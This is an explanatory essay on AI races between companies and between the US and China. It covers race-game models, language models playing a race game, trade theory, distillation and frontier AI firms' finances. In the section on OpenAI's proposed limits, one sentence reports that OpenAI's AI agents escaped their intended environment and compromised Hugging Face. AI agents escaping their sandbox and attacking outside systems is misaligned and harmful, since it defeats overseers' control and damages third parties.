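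They concede that there looks to be limited room for a moratorium now, but argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger. Their evidence includes opinion polls, a 2023 declaration on AI risk signed by 28 countries, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so public alarm doesn't reliably change how much risk a government will accept.

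### A race that unfolds over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of top speed. There is no danger as long as neither company's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. Each company can race at top speed or pace itself, which means advancing no faster than safety research.

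Suppose developing at top speed makes a company's profit grow by 40 percent a year, a rival doing the same reduces that growth by 20 percentage points, and safety research moves at half of top speed. If both companies race, each one's profit grows 10 points a year faster than if both pace themselves to safety research. Suppose also that getting ahead of safety research brings a constant annual risk of disaster. If that risk is below 10 percent, the companies can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. Between 10 and 20 percent, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety research makes pacing sustainable at lower levels of risk. If it moves at three-quarters of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 5 and 10 percent.

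The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as lost profits. At a 9 percent annual risk of disaster, racing would suit both companies but be very bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a company that hid its progress for six months would gain a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival could respond. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep pacing only if this delay in responding is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

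The models differ most in what they assume about winning and disaster:

| Model | What decides who wins | How bad a disaster is | What favors restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability minus safety | As bad as losing to a bitter rival | Low enmity, usually fewer teams |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability minus safety, plus luck | As bad as losing to a bitter rival | Luck matters a lot |
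| Katzke and Futerman | Building superintelligence first | As bad as being at a rival's mercy | Confidence that the rival will hold back |
| Roussel and colleagues | Capability, speed and luck | Can be much worse than losing | Fear of disaster outweighs the prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Nobody wins outright | Ends all profits | High risk, visible progress |

### How people and language models play

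*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models playing a race game with 340 people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. In the main version, two players act as AI companies. Each round, they choose safe or unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more points that round, whatever the other player does.

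The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are tied. But a winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser keeps the points it earned along the way.

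An evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread, predicted unsafe choices 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People didn't follow that pattern, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference in their choices between the two higher risk levels. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The language models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

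GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but an average doesn't show how play varied from race to race. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. The best predictor of a person's choice was the opponent's choice in the previous round, as one would expect if suspicion spreads from one player to the other.

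The game's rules reward small gambles. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. Even at the highest risk level, that round carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything and raises the player's expected score from 59 to about 99. The race is highly decisive in Emery-Xu and colleagues' sense.

The experiment offers little evidence about a catastrophe that hits everyone, because only the winner can suffer the setback. It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. The main comprehension test used a different model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

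### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models have a single prize and stop when somebody wins it. In reality, the loser may build a similar system a few months later. That makes losing less damaging, which should weaken the temptation to race, but more than one dangerous system may then exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's precautions also affect everyone's safety, both countries take fewer precautions. Each bears the full burden of its own precautions, while its rival shares the benefit.

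The models also treat the danger as a number that everybody knows. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise. Disagreement about the risk can be enough to start a race. Suppose *C* is 4 in the worked example, American officials put the risk at 5 percent, and Chinese officials put it at 20 percent. The Americans would race whatever China did. The Chinese would prefer that both held back, but once they expected the Americans to race, they would too.

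Treating the race as a contest between two governments is also a simplification. Each country contains several competing companies, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that extra competitors usually increase the danger. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians facing an election may neglect their country's long-term interest. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also have to restrain these companies and politicians.

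Finally, restraint often depends on each side being able to check the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips that could prove what the chips had been used for. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a batch of ten. Such checks could expose a large secret training project but would be much less useful against theft of a finished model, which might require tampering with only one device. Countries would also have to trust the processor's design and keep track of chips without it.

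### OpenAI's proposed limits

AI companies have begun to ask for the kind of agreement these models describe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its work on new models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

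On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI, so companies could keep racing below each limit. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals.

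OpenAI has also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. If the agreed measure missed some kinds of improvement, a company could stay within a limit while its models improved in those ways, and its rivals might not notice until it had a substantial lead.

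## Does a lead in AI enrich one country at others' expense?

A country that leads in AI can sell it abroad at good prices, and its companies may earn economic rent (profit above what competition would allow) if few others can match them. Countries that buy a new technology usually get much of its benefit through trade, but rent is closer to a fixed sum that goes to one country or another. Both kinds of gain depend on how long the lead lasts.

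### When a trading partner catches up

In David Ricardo's 1817 theory of trade, two countries both gain if each makes what it is relatively best at and buys the rest from the other. A country normally gains again when its partner becomes more productive, because the price of its imports falls relative to the price of its exports. Economists call this an improvement in its terms of trade.

Paul Samuelson described an important exception in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). He imagined an America with 100 workers and a China with 1,000, both making two goods, which we can call software and clothing. An American worker can make 2 units of software or 0.5 units of clothing. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of software or 0.2 units of clothing. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and a country's real income is the square root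 of the product of the amounts of software and clothing it consumes.

Without trade, America makes 100 units of software and 25 of clothing, for an income of 50, or 0.5 per person. With trade, America makes only software and China makes only clothing. Each produces 200 units and trades half to the other, and income per person doubles in both countries.

Now suppose Chinese workers become four times as productive at making clothing. The price of clothing falls by three-quarters, and income per person doubles again in both countries, although all the progress took place in China.

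Suppose instead that Chinese workers improve at software, through invention or imitation, raising each worker's output from 0.05 units to 0.8. They are still less than half as productive as Americans. But a worker in either country can now make four times as much software as clothing, so neither country gains by specializing, and trade stops. American income falls back to its level before trade.

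| Situation | Clothing that one unit of software buys | American income per person | Chinese income per person | World income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.25 in America, 4 in China | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Free trade | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 200 |
| China improves at clothing | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 400 |
| China improves at software | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 250 |

Even in the last case the world is 25 percent richer than it was under free trade, so the change is positive-sum, but America loses half its income. Samuelson called the example overdramatic. A milder version adds a third good, which both countries make until China doubles its productivity and takes over the whole industry. Trade then grows, but America still loses. If people spend equally on all three goods, Samuelson's numbers imply that American income falls by about a fifth.

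Most countries import AI, so progress in either the United States or China should make them better off. The countries at risk are those that sell AI or something AI can replace. Suppose American companies sell $50 billion of AI services abroad each year and Chinese competition forces them to cut prices by 40 percent. The same services now bring in $30 billion, so America loses $20 billion and its foreign customers gain $20 billion. Price cuts within America only move money from American sellers to American buyers. A lead in AI can also hurt countries whose exports it replaces. Samuelson mentions a New York bank that moved its telephone service from South Dakota to Bombay. If American AI took over those calls, India would lose export income.

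The mathematician Ralph Gomory and the economist William Baumol found a turning point in this process, after which one country's further progress can make the other poorer. Gomory, in *Inherent Conflict in International Trade*, explains it in terms of world output and each country's share. Suppose country A has 90 percent of a world output of 110, which gives A 99 and country B 11. B then becomes good at several industries. A's share falls to 75 percent, but world output rises to 140, so A gets 105 and B gets 35. If B keeps improving until the two countries split an output of 160 equally, each gets 80, which is 25 less than A got at the previous stage.

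Gomory and Baumol concluded that the United States gains when much poorer countries such as India or Indonesia develop, but should try to stay ahead of countries near its own level. Sha and Hughes's *New Thinking in International Trade* includes their introduction to the theory and a summary of a 2006 conference where economists debated it. At the conference, Phillip Swagel accepted that one country's development could in theory make another worse off, but argued that in practice China's rise had greatly benefited American consumers through lower prices. Others doubted that such harmful cases existed. Samuelson warned that a country trying to protect itself from such losses may end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot".

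*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, moderately higher barriers between two countries raise welfare by 0.08 percent in the country with more AI capital, mainly by improving its terms of trade. If both countries have the same AI capital and borrowing limits, the barriers instead lower that country's welfare by 0.42 percent. So a lead in AI can let a country gain from dividing the world economy, but in this model the gain is tiny.

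### Competing for a fixed profit

Ricardo's theory assumes so much competition that no company earns rent. In the early 1980s, James Brander and Barbara Spencer asked what governments would do if only a few companies could survive in a world market. Spencer and Brander (2008) define "strategic trade policy", which has no military meaning here, as policy that changes the outcome of competition between such companies.

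*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) illustrates the theory with two aircraft makers, America's Boeing and Europe's Airbus. The market has room for only one of them, and all the buyers live outside America and Europe. The table gives Boeing's profit first.

| Who enters the market | No subsidy | Europe pays Airbus 10 if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Only Boeing | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Only Airbus | 0, 100 | 0, 110 |
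| Both | −5, −5 | −5, 5 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Boeing has a head start and can commit first. Without a subsidy, Boeing enters and Airbus stays out to avoid losing 5. If Europe promises the subsidy before Boeing commits, Airbus will enter whatever Boeing does, because it earns 5 if Boeing enters and 110 if Boeing stays out. Boeing would then lose money by entering, so it stays out. Europe's taxpayers pay 10, Airbus earns 110, and Europe is 100 better off. America loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned.

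This is the best economic argument that a technology race can be zero-sum. If the world had room for only one profitable AI developer, and its customers paid the same whichever country it came from, the United States and China would be competing for a fixed amount of profit.

The argument weakens once America can respond. If it also pays a subsidy of 10, both companies enter and each reports a profit of 5, but each country has a net loss of 5. Each government therefore wants to subsidize only if the other does not. Spencer and Brander also describe a market where both companies can survive. Each country earns 25 if neither government subsidizes exports. A country that subsidizes alone earns 35 and leaves its rival with 5, and if both subsidize they earn 10 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a trade agreement banning subsidies would make both countries richer.

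Buyers complicate the picture further, because they pay less when two companies compete. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated the market for medium-range jets with and without Europe's support for the Airbus A300. In one version, Boeing charged about 40 percent more when it had no rival. In the version they considered more realistic, the subsidy had these effects, in 1974 dollars:

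| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| European buyers | +$1.4 billion |
| European taxpayers | −$1.5 billion |
| American buyers | +$2.3 billion |
| Boeing | −$5.3 billion |
| Buyers elsewhere | +$1.8 billion |

Baldwin and Krugman estimated that Europe roughly broke even on Airbus, the United States lost about $3 billion, and the rest of the world gained. Combined, they lost about $1.2 billion because Airbus duplicated Boeing's development work and had higher production costs. Whether Europe gained depended on how strongly airlines responded to prices, but the United States lost and the rest of the world gained under every assumption tested. A country that buys AI but doesn't make it is in the same position as the rest of the world was with aircraft, so it should welcome a subsidized rival to the leading developer.

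A subsidy may also attract so many companies that none of them earns any rent. Krugman notes that if a market has room for four or five companies, competition passes the subsidy on to foreign buyers. Something similar seems to have happened in China's electric car industry. CSIS reports that China often subsidizes whole industries instead of single companies, which intensifies competition. It also reports that the electric car industry's total profits fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. The same may happen in AI, since at least six Chinese companies are developing advanced models. Rent is more likely to survive in parts of the supply chain with one or two suppliers.

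Governments also need to know a great deal to use this theory well. If companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, the best policy may be to tax exports, not subsidize them. Support for one industry also draws engineers and capital away from others that might have earned more. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026) finds that when products become more useful as more people adopt them, innovation subsidies can benefit both countries under some conditions and only the subsidizing country under others.

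Krugman adds that countries may compete over knowledge as well as profit. If one company's research helps nearby companies but none abroad, each country wants the industry for itself. But foreign companies share the benefit if they can learn from the product by taking it apart. How long a lead in AI can last depends largely on whether such knowledge spreads abroad.

### The case for a lasting lead

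A lead might last if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of a Chinese one when its models become good enough to double the speed of its research. By the time the Chinese developer reaches the same level seven months later, the American developer has done work that would have taken fourteen months at the old speed, so its lead in capability has doubled. But the Chinese developer now also works twice as fast, so it remains seven months behind.

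A larger gap could still matter a lot, especially for military uses or if customers will pay much more for the best model. But the lead can become permanent only if something stops the follower from taking the same path. In distillation, one company trains its model on another's answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, sees this as a way for China to benefit from American progress just as AI begins to speed up its own development. But CNAS (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If so, followers can get some of this acceleration too.

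Size is another advantage. If a model costs $10 billion to develop, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, compared with $500 for a company with 20 million. The larger company can charge less and still spend more on its next model. Krugman's entry table applies to this kind of market because a late entrant may lose money even with an equally good product.

Control of compute could make both advantages last. A rival can copy a model much faster than it can build data centers and chip factories, and by Colin Kahl's figures American firms control about seven times as much compute as Chinese ones. A Chinese developer with an equally good model might still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many experiments, and American export controls are meant to preserve that difference. This seems the strongest of these arguments for a lasting lead, because it doesn't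 depend on keeping ideas secret.

### The case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from widely adopting technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as electricity and computers, than from inventing them first. Widespread adoption takes decades and depends more on ordinary engineers and training than on a few brilliant inventors. Germany led in much of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread new methods of machine-making across far more industries and overtook Britain as the leading economy.

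If Ding is right, a country could lead in AI models and gain less than one that uses them better. It is unclear which country that would be. CSIS compares three surveys that disagree about adoption:

| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, 2024: organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, 2025: organizations using AI commercially | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
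| Microsoft, 2025: working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024, while American companies had adopted cloud computing more widely. The surveys behind these figures measure how widely the technologies are used, not how much each country benefits from them. They are also probably out of date, because adoption has been rising so quickly.

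Followers also have an easier task than leaders. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learned in training so that anyone can download and run it. A company in Brazil can then use the model without paying its developer, and a competitor can study and improve it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

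A short lead limits how much a developer can earn. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on a model and a follower matches it seven months later for $2 billion. If both then charge the same price and serve the same number of customers, the leader has to recover the extra $8 billion during those seven months. It can keep earning rent only by recovering its extra spending this way with each new model, or by giving customers another reason to stay.

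The follower may not earn much either. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. A follower can eliminate much of a leader's rent without collecting it, in which case most of the gain goes to users.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

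The best American models have consistently been ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually by less than a year. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

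Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found only a 2.7 percent difference between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Both this figure and the estimates in months can be right. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87.6. The difference is 2.7 percent, but American models might have passed the Chinese model's score seven months earlier.

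In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it ranked third on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests and Fable 5 on 12. But *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found the model significantly behind the best models at cyber tasks such as turning software flaws into working attacks.

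The value of a lead in AI depends on the task. Chinese models may already be good enough for a company that wants cheap customer service. A government that wants the best cyber weapons has more reason to value a lead of several months.

### How much does distillation explain?

To distill a model, a company sends it a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company doesn't obtain the original model's weights, but it benefits from the leader's extensive research and pays little more than the price of the queries. In Samuelson's terms, distillation is a way for one country to get better at producing the other's export by imitation.

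On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), their advisory alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Just Security reports that in February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

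These accusations concern how much the companies copied, which is different from how much the copying helped them. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and so suggest that it explains most of their progress. Just Security makes the weaker claim that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency gains, which leaves open how much distillation contributed.

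Neither the volume of copied text nor the timing is enough to determine how much distillation helped Chinese developers. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion copied tokens are a small fraction, but well-chosen examples of reasoning can teach a model much more than the same amount of ordinary web text. If the gap shrank after late 2024, distillation might be the reason, but Chinese developers also gained experience and could learn from published research.

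The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains Kimi K3's weakness at cyber tasks. A model trained on another model's answers will probably learn least where that model refuses to answer, and American developers try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks. But Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on those skills.

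Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, expected the abilities of distilled models not to hold up as American companies became better at detecting and blocking distillation. This argument is easier to test. If Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, effective blocking should widen the gap between American and Chinese models within a generation or two of models. If the gap stays about the same, Chinese developers must be able to do most of the work themselves.

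Even heavy reliance on distillation wouldn't prove that American leadership is secure. A company that only imitates can't overtake the leader, but it can still force down the leader's prices.

### What evidence would favor each case?

| What to watch | Favors a lasting lead | Favors diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Grows well beyond 14 months | Stays under a year or shrinks |
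| Progress after companies block distillation | Chinese models fall further behind | Chinese models keep pace |
| Price of a given level of capability | Stays well above cost for years | Falls toward cost once rivals catch up |
| Productivity | Rises mainly in countries with leading developers | Rises wherever companies use AI well |

The gap so far suggests that AI capabilities spread between countries, since Chinese models have repeatedly matched American ones from several months earlier. But if AI research accelerates, the same gap in months could mean a larger difference in capability. Prices would then be better evidence of the lead's value. If customers keep paying far more for the newest American model when one from seven months earlier is almost free, even a short lead is worth a lot.

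## Why do frontier AI companies earn little profit?

In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts for the first time because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss. OpenAI lost far more in 2025.

### Anthropic's accounts

The first version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, only included figures through June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the third-quarter figures that Anthropic added on November 2. The adjusted margins below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

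| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's second quarter was its only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). The company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute reserved years ahead. Anthropic would have had no operating loss if long-term contracts had supplied the same compute for 12 percent less.

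Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company worth $500 billion borrows $10 billion with notes that convert into 2 percent of its shares. If its value doubles, those shares are worth $20 billion, and the company records a $10 billion loss without paying anyone. So Anthropic's reported loss grew as investors valued the company more highly. In the first half of the year this charge made up $72.4 billion of a net loss of $80.7 billion. The charge does reflect a cost to the other shareholders, who own less of the company than if Anthropic had waited and sold shares at the higher price.

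The 15 percent adjusted margin has the opposite problem, because it leaves out some real costs. It implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, which is $3.1 billion better than the operating result. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of the difference, and most of the remaining $1.1 billion must be employee pay in shares. Leaving out the donations is reasonable when judging whether selling AI is profitable, but leaving out the shares is harder to justify, since engineers would otherwise want more cash. If only the donation charge were excluded, Anthropic would have earned about $1.4 billion, an operating margin of 8 percent.

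In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers Anthropic already profitable and points out that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. But that figure leaves out the expense of paying employees in shares, which uses no cash, and it includes interest on money from investors. Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest in those six months, more than its operating loss of $693 million (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*).

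### Paying for compute in advance

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, about $378 billion more by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. At last quarter's rate, Anthropic would bring in $67.8 billion a year, so its revenue has to grow to cover the first year's payments, even before salaries. The payments then average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030.

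Anthropic can't easily back out of its compute contracts if customers lose interest. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion and reports that 70 percent of that amount is non-cancellable. These contracts should reduce Anthropic's need for expensive short-term compute, but the company may have to pay for data center capacity it can't use.

### OpenAI's accounts

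OpenAI's most recent full-year accounts, for 2025, show an operating loss of $20.92 billion and an overall loss of $60.4 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Its costs were about $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI did not publish the accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported the audited figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

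These figures may not reflect OpenAI's current position. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and two quarters later it earned more than two dollars. OpenAI may have improved as well, although Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said in June that OpenAI was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets.

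### How profitable models can make an unprofitable company

An AI developer pays for compute to train a model and again to serve it, which means running it to answer customers' requests. Serving appears to be profitable. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models had risen from 38 percent to more than 70 percent within a few months. PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, put Anthropic's gross margin at only about 44 percent in the second quarter, probably because it counted different costs. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter and had revenue of $11.6 billion, so even if all of that compute had gone to serving customers, 52 percent of revenue would have been left after paying for it. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) also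 thinks serving clearly has a positive gross margin, but adds that developers are very far from settling how to price their models.

Frontier AI developers have to use the income from each model to train the next. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion training model A in the first year. In the second year, A brings in $30 billion and costs $12 billion to serve, for a profit of $8 billion after training costs. But the developer also spends $25 billion that year training model B, so the company loses $7 billion for the year. In the third year, B brings in $75 billion and costs $30 billion to serve, for a profit of $20 billion after training costs, but by then the developer is also paying to train model C.

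| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 30 | 75 |
| Cost of serving customers | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Cost of training the next model | 10 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Company's profit | −10 | −7 | −17.5 |

Models A and B both make money, but the company loses $34.5 billion over three years. If it didn't train model C, it would make a $45 billion profit in the third year but have no new model to sell in the fourth.

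Whether the company makes a profit depends on how fast training costs grow. In the example, each model earns a gross profit of 1.8 times its training cost, so the company loses money whenever the next model costs more than 1.8 times as much to train as the last. If C cost $40 billion, the company would make a $5 billion profit in the third year. The example assumes that training costs grow 2.5-fold each year, close to the rate of about 2.4-fold that Epoch AI estimates for frontier models since 2016.

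In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue that AI developers have an incentive to put every dollar back into the next training run, because a company that slows down lets its rivals catch up. A developer could in principle stop training new models and live off its existing ones, but they think this is impossible in practice. They compare AI developers to EMI, a British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but EMI had spent all its scanner revenue on trying to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed a rescue. Anthropic seems to see its position similarly. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself.

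The EMI comparison doesn't prove that AI developers will also fail. The developer in the example might be right to lose money for several years if training costs eventually level off while customers keep paying, but not if rivals force its prices down first.

### Rivals and falling prices

Model B in the example earns a gross profit of $3.75 billion a month, so it takes almost seven months to recover its $25 billion training cost. In 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months. If an equally good open-weight model comes out four months after B and the price immediately falls to the cost of serving, B will have earned only $15 billion, leaving $10 billion of its training cost unrecovered.

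Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect something like this because a company that uses a language model can switch to another by changing a setting, whereas people stay on a social network to be where their friends are. Customers could also move to a less capable model if leading developers raised their prices too far. When they wrote, the most popular Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

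But that price gap is also evidence against them, because Anthropic was charging about 22 times as much as MiniMax and still growing quickly, so many customers did not consider the cheaper model a substitute. Nishball and colleagues argue that open models remain noticeably worse at real office work, whatever their test scores. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that its customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. This doesn't prove that they are locked in, since customers who are rapidly finding new uses for AI may have little reason to shop around until their bills get too high.

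Some customers are already spending on AI faster than they budgeted for. Evans wrote in June that Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget. Kedrosky estimates that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, so a fall in prices reduces its revenue quickly. Anthropic reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is slightly more than its operating loss, though Anthropic might have sold less at the old prices.

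A developer's margin can rise even when it cuts its price. In November 2025 Anthropic released a new version of Opus, then its most capable line of models, at a third of the previous price. Nishball and colleagues think its margin on Opus rose anyway because better chips and software had made the model so much cheaper to serve. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $15 to $5 per million tokens while its cost falls from $8 to $1.50. Its gross margin rises from 47 to 70 percent, but its gross profit per million tokens falls from $7 to $3.50. It has to sell twice as many tokens to have the same amount to spend on its next model.

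The most dangerous rivals may be other leading developers. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to a strong release from OpenAI. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the cryptocurrency company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on AI because "someone can jump over everybody else". Customers who think this way will avoid long contracts with developers, but developers are signing compute contracts that last until the 2040s.

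### The resellers' share

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where companies can buy Claude along with their other cloud services. Anthropic doesn't have to find or bill these customers itself, but the marketplaces charge for the service and also sell competing models.

Even a modest reseller commission matters to a developer with thin margins. Suppose a developer makes half of its $100 million in sales through resellers that keep 20 percent, or $10 million. If its operating margin is 5 percent, its operating profit is $5 million, half of what the resellers receive. The resellers also don't bear the risk that its next model fails.

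Amazon seems to benefit from this arrangement. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) found that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud division rose by 2.1 percentage points in one quarter, mainly because customers spent more on Claude. Other cloud companies' margins were flat or falling.

### Are developers starting to keep more of the gains?

Nishball and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that "AI labs are capturing all the value now". They think the common view that chip companies make money while AI developers lose it is out of date, though they agree that chip, memory and power companies collected almost all the gains from 2023 to 2025. They think this changed in December 2025, when AI agents became good enough to do long tasks on their own. Customers were suddenly willing to pay much more, just as the cost of serving models was falling.

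They give two reasons why competition won't eliminate these profits: customers pay extra for the best model, and compute is so scarce that no developer can serve the whole market. A developer that already sells everything it can produce gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

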